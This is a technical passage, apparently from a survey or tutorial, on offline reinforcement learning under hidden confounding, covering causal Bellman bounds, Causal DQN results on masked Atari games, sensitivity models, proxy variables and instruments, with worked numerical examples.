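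These bounds can still speed up a learner that runs its own trials. In one version of the example, the upper bound for one poor policy was 0.628, below the 0.676 that the best policy earns, and the learner that used the bounds had much lower regret than the one that didn't. In another version, the corresponding bound was 0.988, and the records made no difference.

A known causal diagram allows tighter bounds. *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2020) uses independences in the diagram to combine bounds from different groups of patients. Suppose physicians gave a drug to 98% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and the diagram implies that the response to the drug does not depend on age. The younger patients' records then determine the response to within 0.02 for both groups.

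The paper tests this on a simulated lung cancer problem, in which a physician decides whether to order a further test and then chooses between surgery and radiotherapy. With bounds from two million records, the new algorithm found the best policy almost immediately, while the 2019 algorithm with its own bounds needed about 4,000 trials. The new algorithm also uses the diagram to reduce how many quantities it must learn, so tighter bounds account for only part of the improvement.

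### If the hidden variable persists

The causal Bellman equation gives narrower intervals because of the fresh-draw assumption, which is that U is drawn anew each round. Suppose a learner has records of the repeated two-action game but does not make this assumption. To bound the reward in round t from always taking action 1, it can use only the sequences in which the actor took action 1 in all of the first t rounds, a share of 0.5ᵗ. By the tenth round, the bounds are about 0.0009 and 0.9999. The discounted total is then bounded between 0.82 and 9.91, compared with 4.5 and 9.5 under the assumption. Similarly, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* found that bounds without the assumption were too wide for practical use.

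If the assumption is false, the narrower bounds can be wrong. For example, suppose a clinic chooses between two drugs by flipping a coin. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that never changes. Patients with the trait feel better after drug 1, and those without it feel better after drug 2. A month later, only patients who feel better and have the trait recover. Drug 1 therefore cures half of all patients, and drug 2 cures nobody.

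Suppose the recorded state shows only whether a patient feels better. Half of the patients who feel better recover, because the records mix those who took drug 1 with those who took drug 2. The causal Bellman equation treats this 50% as a property of the state.

| | True recovery rate | Causal Bellman bounds | Treatment-sequence bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 50% | 12.5–37.5% | 25–75% |
| Drug 2 | 0% | 12.5–37.5% | 0–50% |

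Both true rates fall outside the causal Bellman bounds, even though the clinic chose the drugs at random. The equation fails because the drug affects which patients reach the "feels better" state, and the hidden trait still matters after they reach it.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* proves that the error of fitted Q-evaluation can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the hidden variable has memory, even with unlimited data and a behaviour policy that ignores the hidden variable. With rewards between 0 and 1, no error can grow faster than that.

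In the clinic, adding the earlier drug to the recorded state solves the problem. Patients who feel better after drug 1 then form a separate state in which everyone recovers, and the causal Bellman bounds match the treatment-sequence bounds. With longer histories, this approach divides the records among more states, many of which will contain too few patients to give useful estimates.

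## Learning a cautious policy from confounded demonstrations

Value iteration on the causal Bellman equation stores a number for every state and action. That works on a board with nine squares, but in a video game the state is an image, and a learner rarely sees the same image twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, instead uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the image. Causal DQN, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trains the same kind of network to estimate the lower bound on the best value.

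### One update, step by step

An ordinary DQN keeps recorded steps in a memory and trains on random batches of them. For a step with state s, action x, reward y and next state s′, it moves its output for x towards the target y + γ max Q(s′, x′). The other actions get no target. Causal DQN gives every action one:

- for the recorded action, y + γ max_x′ Q(s′, x′);
- for every other action, a + γ min_s∗ max_x′ Q(s∗, x′).

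Here a is the lowest possible reward and s∗ ranges over possible next states. Suppose a learner is studying Pong with three actions (up, down and stay), rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The demonstrator moved up and got a reward of 0. One update then goes as follows:

1. The learner looks up the network's best value for the next screen, say 0.5. The target for "up" is 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495.
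2. It draws a number of possible next screens at random and finds the network's best value for each, say 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. It takes the lowest, −0.4, as the value of the worst next state.
3. The target for both "down" and "stay" is −1 + 0.99 × (−0.4) = −1.396.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the squared differences between the three outputs and their targets.

Minimizing squared error moves each output towards the average of its targets. If the demonstrator moves up in 80% of the records from this screen, and the targets stay the same, the output for "up" approaches 0.8 × 0.495 + 0.2 × (−1.396) ≈ 0.12. The learner therefore accounts for the propensity in the bound without estimating it, as the temporal-difference algorithms of the previous section do.

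We can rearrange the bound to show what the learner is comparing. Let W be the worst-case target and M(s, x) the average target for x in the records where the demonstrator took x. Then

Q_low(s, x) = W + P(x | s) · [M(s, x) − W]

The cautious policy picks the action with the largest product of propensity and the gap between its average target and the worst case, W. If W is far below everything in the records, the propensity matters most, so the learner mostly copies the demonstrator's most common action. For example, with W = −10, an action that the demonstrator took 70% of the time and that has an average target of 1 gets a bound of −2.3, while an action taken 30% of the time with an average target of 2 gets −6.4.

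### The guarantee in the exact case

If the learner has computed the bound exactly, the cautious policy earns at least V_low in the true environment. We can check this one step at a time. If the learner follows the policy for one step and then receives V_low of the next state as a final reward, the average total is at least V_low of the current state, because the bound assumes the worst for every case the records leave open. By the same argument, replacing the final reward with another step of the policy and a new final reward cannot lower the average total. After n steps, the final reward is discounted by γⁿ, so its contribution vanishes as n grows and the average total approaches the policy's true value, which must therefore be at least V_low.

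A policy with this guarantee can still perform poorly. Like the worst-case rule for a single decision, Causal DQN with exact values would take the wrong action in both the two-action game and the shop. In the shop, it would earn 1.8 when 8.2 is possible.

The guaranteed value can also be very low. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, the recorded rewards average zero, and no action has a propensity above 90% in any state. The worst case then applies to at least one step in ten, and V_low is at most −10, which is as bad as losing ten points in Pong immediately. Such a bound is almost useless for predicting the final score, but it can still rank the actions usefully, and the policy depends only on that ranking.

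### Twelve masked Atari games

Li and colleagues tested Causal DQN on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator was a trained agent with memory that saw the whole screen in colour. The learner saw four consecutive greyscale frames with parts of the screen masked. To choose the masks, the experimenters mapped which areas influenced the demonstrator's decisions and covered those that a human player could do without.

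The first of three baselines was a DQN that learned from the demonstrator's play. The second did the same with a memory added to its network, and the third, the "interventional" baseline, learned by playing the masked game itself. Each learner trained for one million steps, with five random seeds per game. The table gives average scores and, for each game, the best of the three baselines.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | Best DQN baseline | Causal DQN |
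|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Score, lives | 232 | 59 | 283 |
| Asterix | Score, lives | 3,081 | 650 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | Score, time, right half of the ring | 89.0 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 5 | 131 |
| Chopper Command | Score, lives, radar map | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | Score, the gopher's tunnel | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Score, lives | 35,400 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
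| Ms. Pac-Man | Score, lives | 2,317 | 1,192 | 1,748 |
| Pong | Score, opponent's paddle | 20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | Colour | 4,421 | 323 | 4,459 |
| Road Runner | Score, lives, parts of the scenery | 16,561 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |

If we divide each score by the demonstrator's and average over the games, Causal DQN gets 1.04 and the baselines get 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09. If we instead measure progress from random play towards the demonstrator's score, Causal DQN gets 1.08 and the baselines get at most 0.18, so the result holds on both measures.

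In Pong, the demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. A learner that doesn't see the opponent finds that centre shots nearly always win in the demonstrations. The baselines lost almost every point. Causal DQN learned to follow the ball and hit it into the corners, where the game's built-in opponent fails to reach it, and won every point.

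In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that digs up from below. The demonstrator follows the gopher along its tunnel so that the farmer is already close when a hole opens. With the tunnel masked, Causal DQN learned to wait near the centre and move only when the gopher breaks through. This simpler strategy scored about a third more than the demonstrator's.

Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, though by less than 1% in Pong and Qbert. The theory doesn't predict these wins, since no policy's lower bound can exceed the behaviour policy's value. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant details of the screen, which the masks removed for the learner.

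With a stronger demonstrator, the average fell to 0.55 of the demonstrator's score, and Causal DQN beat it only in Gopher. Its own scores still rose in seven games, including Breakout, where it went from 131 to 408. It failed completely in two:

- In Boxing, it lost with a score of −17, because the new demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. When the experimenters masked the left half instead, Causal DQN reached the maximum of 100.
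- In Asterix, it scored 586 against the demonstrator's 250,182. This demonstrator often varied its action in the same situation, and Li and colleagues suspect that a learner with one fixed action per state can't represent such behaviour. The bound itself may also be to blame, since several equally good actions that share the demonstrator's choices all have low propensities and therefore low bounds.

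### What the Atari results leave open

The baselines had little time to learn. Li and colleagues report that the interventional DQN usually starts to improve after about three million steps, three times the length of the experiment. They conclude that the masked games are hard but learnable, and that Causal DQN needs fewer steps. The comparison therefore shows that Causal DQN learns faster, but not that a DQN learning from its own play would end up with a worse policy.

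It is also unclear how much confounding the games contain. In six of them, the mask covers only the score and the remaining lives. Yet in Breakout, one of the six, the DQN that learned from the memoryless demonstrator scored 1.2, below the 1.7 of random play. A hidden score display can hardly explain a result that low. A more likely cause is a well-known problem in offline learning that arises even without confounders. The network poorly estimates the values of actions that are rare in the data, the maximum in the target selects the overestimates, and no data correct them. Causal DQN avoids this problem because every record supplies a low target for every action the demonstrator didn't take.

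The demonstrator also played live while the learner trained, rather than supplying a fixed dataset. With some probability, a random action replaced the demonstrator's. Random actions don't depend on the masked part of the screen, so they are in effect small experiments. Given a record of which actions were random, a learner could estimate the true rewards and transitions from those steps alone.

The games also violate the assumption that hidden noise is drawn independently at every step. The opponent's paddle in Pong moves gradually, and the number of lives may stay the same for hundreds of frames. The learner's four frames don't show the paddle's position, though they contain some clues about it, such as the path of the ball. The proof of the guarantee therefore doesn't cover these games, and the clinic example in the previous section showed that the bounds can be wrong when a hidden variable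 persists.

Even with fresh noise, the neural network's output would not be a certified lower bound. The lowest value in a random sample of states is usually higher than the lowest value overall, which makes the bound too optimistic. The network's errors can raise or lower the bound, and they are likely to be largest on screens that the demonstrator never reached. A high score in the masked game is still evidence that the policy works there.

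### Is it the causal bound or ordinary caution?

Ordinary offline methods also avoid actions that are rare in the data. Conservative Q-learning, for example, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the learner favours and raises those of recorded actions. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* treats hidden confounding as a separate problem from poor coverage of actions and argues that the values from conservative Q-learning don't correct for confounding. This is right in principle, because accumulating more records can weaken ordinary caution but not the causal bound.

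In practice, the two kinds of caution can lead to the same action. The Atari study can't separate them because all three baselines are versions of DQN. It doesn't include conservative Q-learning or behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action. Behaviour cloning would be an especially useful comparison because the bound often favours the demonstrator's most common action.

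*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In its 25 tasks, a simulated robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles and handles objects in a scene. The recorded actions come from an expert that knew the exact positions of everything, while the learner gets only blurry, partly blocked images. The baselines include two established cautious methods. ReBRAC penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating actions absent from the data.

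| Group of five tasks | Implicit Q-learning | ReBRAC | Flow Q-learning | Causal Flow Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 64% | 82% | 65% | 81% |
| Two cubes | 11% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| Scene | 26% | 28% | 41% | 43% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 2% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Average relative to flow Q-learning | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

The advantage is much smaller than in the Atari games. The new method roughly ties with ReBRAC on one cube and with implicit Q-learning on two, but neither baseline does well across all five groups. The fairest comparison is with flow Q-learning, which the new method modifies, and the gain there is 21%.

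The causal bound may not explain much of this gain. The paper warns that a minimum over all states or a whole batch, as in Causal DQN, can be too pessimistic. Its method instead trains several value networks and, where the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, uses their lowest estimate for the learner's action. But the networks learn from ordinary targets on the confounded data, so with enough records they would all settle near the same biased value. Disagreement between them mainly reflects a shortage of data, so much of the method's success may come from ordinary caution where data are scarce.

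*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for worst-case reasoning. In one of its tasks, an agent can reach a goal in about 13 steps through a windy corridor beside lava, or in about 39 steps by a safe route. The demonstrator feels the wind and usually takes the corridor, pausing whenever a step would be dangerous. In the recordings, stepping forward in the corridor therefore almost never ends in the lava.

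Huang and colleagues train a model to predict what would have happened if the agent had stepped forward when the demonstrator waited. The records don't contain these outcomes, so the researchers steer the model towards states that an unskilled agent reached, such as the lava. For continuous actions, where the demonstrator almost never repeats exactly the same action, they also assume that similar actions have similar results. The learner then trains on trajectories that the model generates.

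| Task | Worst-case model | Behaviour cloning | Implicit Q-learning | Same method without the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 92% | Below 60% | 51% | 51% |
| Swamp maze | 100% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Four-legged robot with falling rocks | 82% | 50% | 62% | 63% |

In the first two tasks, the learner with the worst-case model always took the safe route. In the swamp, the three baselines in the table always took the shortcut across three cells, each of which traps the agent 30% of the time. An agent that can't see the traps crosses safely with probability 0.7³ ≈ 34%, which matches their results. Copying the demonstrator's usual action and ordinary caution both fail here because the shortcut is the best-recorded route in the data.

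The method still did best in the rock task, where the hidden variable persists because each hazard stays on or off for a whole episode. However, its model also trained on forced crossings, in which the experimenters overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. These crossings provided experimental data on the outcomes that confounded records leave out, so the 82% doesn't measure what worst-case reasoning can achieve from demonstrations alone.

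Zhang is an author of all three papers, so these comparisons aren't independent, and the corridor and the mazes were built so that the demonstrator's favourite route is a trap. Other groups have tested different remedies. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that a causal policy did about 65% better than a standard one on confounded offline data. It corrected the estimates with observable signals related to the hidden variable rather than with worst-case bounds. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* estimates how much uncertainty the confounding causes and accounts for it during learning.

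*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) corrects for confounding by reweighting or resampling the records. Either correction can be combined with a plain DQN or with conservative Q-learning, so experimenters can switch caution and the correction on and off separately. Using the same design on the masked Atari games, with behaviour cloning and an unmasked version of each game, would show how much of Causal DQN's advantage is due to confounding.

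## What stronger assumptions add

The bounds so far hold even if the hidden variable completely determines the recorded actions. Many hidden variables have less influence. For example, a doctor who notices that a patient is frail may become more likely to prescribe a drug but still often decide against it. If we can assume a limit on how much the hidden variable changes the odds of an action, we get narrower bounds. Other assumptions let us determine the interventional reward exactly.

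### Limiting the odds of an action

The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares the odds at a particular value u of the hidden variable with the overall odds in the records. Let p be the propensity P(x | s), and let p_u be P(x | s, u), the probability that the behaviour policy takes x when the hidden variable equals u. The model assumes that

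1/Λ ≤ [p_u / (1 − p_u)] / [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Λ

for every state, action and value of u. The number Λ is the sensitivity parameter. At Λ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the action. At Λ = 2, it can move a propensity of 50% to anywhere between 33% and 67%. In the two-action example, the overall odds of action 1 are 1, but they are 9 when U = 1 and 1/9 when U = 0, so the true strength is Λ = 9.

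To turn this limit into bounds, we first ask why the records mislead. Records of action x contain too many occasions on which u made x likely. By Bayes' rule, a value u that occurs with probability P(u | s) overall makes up a share P(u | s) · p_u/p of the records of x. We can undo the distortion by giving each record the weight p/p_u:

E[Y | s, do(x)] = E[(p/p_u) · Y | s, x]

For action 1, a record with U = 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and one with U = 0 gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0 = 0.5, the correct value.

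A learner that can't see U doesn't know these weights, but rearranging the assumption gives limits on them:

p + (1 − p)/Λ ≤ p/p_u ≤ p + (1 − p)Λ

The weights must also average 1 over the records of x. To find the lowest possible average reward, we therefore give the largest weight to the worst rewards and the smallest weight, α = p + (1 − p)/Λ, to the rest. The weights average 1 when the worst group makes up a share 1/(1 + Λ) of the records. The lower bound is then

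α · (average reward for x) + (1 − α) · (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) share of those rewards)

The upper bound uses the highest share of the rewards instead of the lowest. At Λ = 3, α is 2/3, and the lowest quarter of the rewards for action 1 contains all the zeros (10% of the records) and some of the ones (15%), so it averages 0.6. The lower bound is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.80.

| Λ | Action 1 | Action 0 |
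|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.60–0.94 | 0.60 |
| 9 (true strength) | 0.50–0.94 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.45–0.95 | 0.30–0.80 |

The interval for action 0 stays at 0.60 for every finite Λ because all of its recorded rewards are 0.6, and reweighting identical numbers doesn't change their average. The interval widens only when we remove the limit. A finite Λ implies that the actor has some chance of taking each action at every value of U, so any reward that an action can produce will eventually appear in the records. Without a limit, there might be a value of U at which the actor never takes action 0, and the reward there could be anything.

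This implication is easy to overlook and often false. If doctors never give penicillin to patients with an allergy that the records omit, no finite Λ is correct. No finite Λ is correct in the shop either, because the stock and the handling error together determine the order.

### What a limit can settle

Records from one behaviour policy can't prove that one action is better than another if the hidden variable may fully determine the action. Any finite Λ rules that out, so the records can then support a ranking. A learner that assumes Λ = 3 would calculate that action 1 is worth at least 0.80 and action 0 exactly 0.60. It would conclude that action 1 is better by at least 0.2, when action 1 is actually worse by 0.1.

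The lower bound for action 1 falls to 0.60 at Λ = 7, and beyond that point the recommendation is no longer certain. A learner that sets Λ below 7 is therefore certain of a wrong recommendation. It can't detect the mistake from the records, because the earlier model in which the actor flips a coin has Λ = 1 and fits them equally well.

Even with the correct Λ of 9, the learner can't rank the actions, so a correct assumption about the confounding doesn't guarantee a correct choice. The choice depends on the decision rule. The worst-case rule picked action 1 without a limit on the confounding, but now picks action 0, which guarantees 0.60, compared with 0.50 for action 1. The minimax-regret rule still picks action 1, which could fall short of action 0 by at most 0.10, while action 0 could fall short of action 1 by 0.34.

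An analyst can report the value of Λ at which the conclusion changes, instead of relying on a single Λ. A doctor or a manager can then draw on experience to dispute a claim such as "Action 1 is better unless something unrecorded changes the odds of choosing it by more than a factor of seven." *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* reports its results this way and calls the threshold the design sensitivity.

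### Sharper bounds for a single decision

A simple method that gives every positive reward the smallest weight, ignoring the requirement that the weights average 1, produces lower bounds that are looser than necessary. At Λ = 3, its lower bounds are 0.60 for action 1 and 0.40 for action 0, although the same assumption supports 0.80 and 0.60.

Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, trace how the use of Tan's model spread. A fast algorithm from 2019 revived interest in the model, and Kallus and Zhou used the model to search for the policy with the highest lower bound. When a learner compares thousands of policies, the one that ranks first may do so because sampling error inflated its estimated bound. Kallus and Zhou therefore proved a limit on the estimation error that holds for all policies in a class at once.

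According to *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), these earlier methods used neither sharp bounds nor the most precise estimators. The paper provides both for any finite number of actions. Its bounds are as narrow as the data and the sensitivity model allow, and its estimator is semiparametrically efficient, which means roughly that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) works with two actions and has policymakers set Λ from their prior beliefs about the confounding. Better estimators reduce the number of records a learner needs, but even a perfect estimate of the bound at Λ = 3 would still lead the learner to the wrong action in the two-action example.

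### A robust Bellman equation

If the hidden noise takes a fresh value at every step, the same reweighting works for sequences. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou apply it to the whole target of the Bellman equation, the reward plus the value of the next state. With a discount factor, the target is G = Y + γ max_x′ Q_low(S′, x′), and the equation becomes

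Q_low(s, x) = α · E[G | s, x] + (1 − α) · (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) share of G, given s and x)

In the two-action game repeated with γ = 0.9, this method at Λ = 9 gives a lower bound on total reward of 5 for always taking action 1 and 6 for always taking action 0. Its cautious policy therefore takes action 0, which is the right action. The causal Bellman equation gave lower bounds of 4.5 and 3, so its cautious policy took action 1. At Λ = 3, the method's lower bound for always taking action 1 would be 8, but doing so earns 5.

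The two equations also treat unrecorded next states differently. When the rules allowed the two-action game to end but no recorded game did, the causal lower bound dropped from 4.5 to about 0.82. At any finite Λ, the robust equation rules out such an ending because it reweights only next states that followed the action in the records. In the windy gridworld, it therefore wrongly assigns zero probability to a step down ending in the bottom-left corner, which never happens in the records but has a true probability of 10%.

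Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that their bounds are sharp for two actions. With more actions, the equation finds the worst case for each action separately. There may be no single behaviour policy that produces all of these worst cases, so the bounds remain valid but can be too wide.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* avoids this looseness by requiring the action probabilities to add up to 1 at every value of u. In a 22-state test problem, its joint bounds showed that a new policy was at least as good as the behaviour policy at every Λ it tried, up to 10. The separate bounds showed this only below Λ = 3. The paper also adds a second limit, Δ, on how far the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state. Experts on the system may be able to judge this limit. In a 16-state gridworld, Δ = 2 guaranteed an improvement at every Λ, while the separate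 bounds without Δ again stopped guaranteeing one before Λ reached 3.

In large problems, the learner must estimate the threshold that marks off the lowest share of G, and errors in that estimate distort the values. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction term to the target that cancels the error to first order, so a small mistake in the threshold has a much smaller effect on Q. They tested it in a simulation with 25 state features, 5,000 samples and four steps. At Λ = 2, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the values from 0.69 to 0.41. At Λ = 15, it reduced the error from 433 to 2.7, and the share of wrong actions from 8.2% to 0.004%. The correction matters more as Λ grows because the lowest share shrinks, leaving fewer records to estimate the threshold from.

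A larger Λ lowers the guaranteed value. For a simple linear system with normally distributed noise, Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that the gap between the ordinary estimate and the robust bound grows at most with the logarithm of Λ. The horizon can matter much more. The gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if the effects of a disturbance fade over time, but it can grow exponentially if they are amplified.

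### Bounds on the long-run average

Kallus and Zhou use a different method for problems without a final step. They evaluate a policy by its long-run average reward, which depends on how often the policy visits each state. The unknown in their method is a ratio w(s), which compares how often the new policy and the behaviour policy visit state s.

In the long run, the flow of visits into a state must match the number of visits to it. This gives a balance equation for the ratios, with coefficients that depend on the unknown probabilities p_u. For any proposed set of ratios, a linear program can check whether some p_u within the limit Λ satisfies the equation. The bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards among the ratios that pass. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp and that estimates from data converge to them.

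Finding the lowest and highest values is hard because the ratios and the probabilities must be varied together. An exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so the paper also offers an approximate gradient method. If that method stops at a solution that isn't the true extreme, the reported interval will be too narrow.

The paper's version of the fresh-draw assumption requires w to be the same at every value of the hidden variable. Kallus and Zhou write that this allows for a trait that stays fixed for each person, such as socioeconomic status. Bruns-Smith and Zhou later wrote that socioeconomic status, for example, violates the assumption unless the recorded state contains good proxies for it. The later view seems right, because if a fixed trait influences a patient's treatment, it also influences which health states the patient reaches under the behaviour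 policy, so w will usually differ between people with and without the trait.

### One confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues allow the hidden variable to persist but assume that it affects only one decision, at a known step. Their example is an emergency physician who decides on antibiotics partly from unrecorded impressions, followed by a care team that works from standard protocols and recorded measurements.

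Their sensitivity parameter, Γ, compares the odds of an action at any two values of the hidden variable, whereas Λ compares the odds at one value with the overall odds. In the two-action example, the odds of action 1 are 9 at one value and 1/9 at the other, so Γ is 81, the square of Λ.

The method bounds the average reward that x would have given when the behaviour policy chose something else. For a single decision, the lower bound is the number κ that satisfies

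Γ · E[max(κ − Y, 0) | x] = E[max(Y − κ, 0) | x]

For action 1, this becomes 81 × 0.1κ = 0.9(1 − κ), so κ = 0.1, which is exactly the average reward action 1 would have earned in the rounds where the actor took action 0. A learner can find κ by regression with a squared error that counts overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. This also works when states and rewards are continuous. For longer sequences, importance sampling adjusts for the later decisions. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the bound if the regression model has the right form.

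They tested the method on a sepsis simulator in which patients receive up to five rounds of treatment. One policy always gives antibiotics at the start, the other never does, and both act optimally afterwards. They generated records with a true Γ of 5. The method's bounds showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, whereas a simpler bound that multiplies or divides the importance weights by Γ showed this only up to 1.75.

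A second test simulated language therapy for minimally verbal children with autism. One policy started with a behavioural intervention and added a speech-generating device for slow responders, and the other used the device throughout. In one version, the first policy was worse, but the standard estimate from confounded records made it look better. With Γ set to its true value of 2, the bounds correctly showed that confounding alone could explain this apparent advantage.

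The same bounds were much less informative in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, which compared them with bounds that assume fresh draws, in problems where only the first decision was confounded. In a problem with three states, the uncorrected estimate was 0.52, the fresh-draw lower bound was 0.25 and the bound from Namkoong and colleagues was 0.04. In another with eight states, the three values were 0.70, 0.40 and 0.03. The gap between the bounds comes from letting the hidden variable persist. Part of it may also come from the different sensitivity models, but the persistent-variable bounds were still unusable in two of the four test problems when both methods used the same parameter value.

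Extending the method to a few confounded decisions would be useful, but the optimisation then involves products of unknown weights and is no longer convex, so the technique of Namkoong and colleagues doesn't apply.

A hidden variable that never changes can help the learner, because every step of a sequence carries information about it. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* uses this information to sort sequences into groups. If frail and robust patients respond differently over many visits, a clustering algorithm can separate them, and the learner can treat each group as its own decision process. The paper proves how much data this requires and describes the result as the first of its kind for evaluation under confounding. In the sepsis simulator, the method clearly outperformed versions of the same algorithms that ignored the hidden variable. Clustering will fail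 if the groups behave alike or the sequences are too short to tell them apart.

### Adjusting for a measured cause

Clustering tries to reconstruct the hidden variable. If somebody recorded it, the learner can use the weighted average described earlier for frailty:

E[Y | s, do(x)] = Σ_u P(u | s) · E[Y | s, x, u]

In the two-action example, action 1 has an average reward of 1 when U = 1 and 0 when U = 0. Each value of U occurs half the time, so the formula gives 0.5. The formula fails if the behaviour policy never takes x at some value of u, as happens in the shop.

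Adjusting for an imperfect measurement of U doesn't fully correct the reward either. Suppose a sensor W matches U in 80% of rounds. Among the records of action 1, the average reward is 0.973 when W = 1 and 0.692 when W = 0. Adjusting for W as if it were U gives the mean of these two numbers, 0.83. That is closer to 0.5 than the original 0.9, but action 1 still ranks above action 0.

### Proxies for the hidden variable

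Two imperfect measurements can do what one cannot. Add a second sensor, V, that also matches U 80% of the time and makes its errors independently of W. Neither sensor affects the reward, and the action affects neither sensor. Proximal causal inference, a method for using such proxies, looks for a function h that satisfies the first equation below for every value v, and then averages it:

E[Y | x, v] = E[h(W, x) | x, v]

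E[Y | do(x)] = E[h(W, x)]

For action 1, the average reward is 0.973 when V = 1 and 0.692 when V = 0, and W is 1 in 78.4% and 61.5% of those records, respectively. The learner therefore has two equations:

0.784 h(1) + 0.216 h(0) = 0.973

0.615 h(1) + 0.385 h(0) = 0.692

The solution, before rounding, is h(1) = 4/3 and h(0) = −1/3. Since W is 1 in half of all rounds, the average of h is 0.5, which is the true reward, and the learner has recovered it without observing U.

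The method fails if either sensor is unrelated to U. If V carries no information about U, the two equations are identical and have infinitely many solutions. The method also fails if U has more relevant values than the proxies can distinguish. Even when it doesn't fail outright, weak proxies can make the estimate unreliable. If W matched U only 55% of the time, h would have to equal 5.5 and −4.5 for the two values of W, so small sampling errors in the records would become large errors in the estimate. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that analysts also can't verify from the data whether the proxies carry enough information about U.

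When decisions are made in sequence, the recorded data may already contain proxies for the hidden confounders. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* considers a phone app that tells people with diabetes when to inject insulin. Meals and exercise affect both the injections and the blood sugar level but don't appear in the data. The next blood sugar reading partly indicates whether the person has just eaten.

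The paper assumes that the hidden values are drawn independently at each step and that a model fitted beforehand gives the probability of each value, given the current state, the action and the next state. It proves that these assumptions identify the policy's value, unless two different reward functions would produce the same average rewards for every combination of state, action and next state. A further theorem bounds the error when the hidden values are only nearly independent over time. The remaining difficulty is obtaining the model of the hidden values, which the paper takes as given.

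*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies in model-based learning, where a learner estimates how the environment works and then plans within that model. In its setting, an expert sees a context that affects both rewards and transitions, but the records contain only states, actions and rewards. The method uses proxies to correct the average reward, then learns a policy from the corrected reward and a transition model.

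The correction doesn't extend to the transitions. The method averages them over the contexts in which the expert took each action:

Σ_z P(s′ | s, x, z) · P(z | s, x)

A learner that sets its own action would need P(z | s) instead of P(z | s, x), because its choice carries no information about the context z. The resulting model therefore combines a corrected reward with the transition probabilities from the records. Correcting the reward would change nothing in the windy gridworld, where every step gives a reward of −1 and only the transitions are confounded.

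### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes the action, has no connection with the hidden variable, and affects the reward only through the action. In the airline example from Shao, holiday demand raises both ticket prices and sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they raise prices for reasons unrelated to the holidays. If Z is 1 when fuel is expensive and 0 otherwise, the effect of a one-unit change in the price X on sales Y is

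(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

Suppose that when fuel is expensive, tickets cost $20 more on average and an airline sells 10 fewer per flight. The formula gives a loss of half a ticket per flight for each dollar added to the price.

The formula fails if the instrument has its own effect on the reward. When fuel is expensive, some drivers might fly instead, adding five sales per flight. The price increase alone would then have reduced sales by 15, or 0.75 per dollar, so the estimate of 0.5 would be too low. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If expensive fuel raised ticket prices by only $2, the same five extra sales would shift the estimate by 2.5 tickets per dollar.

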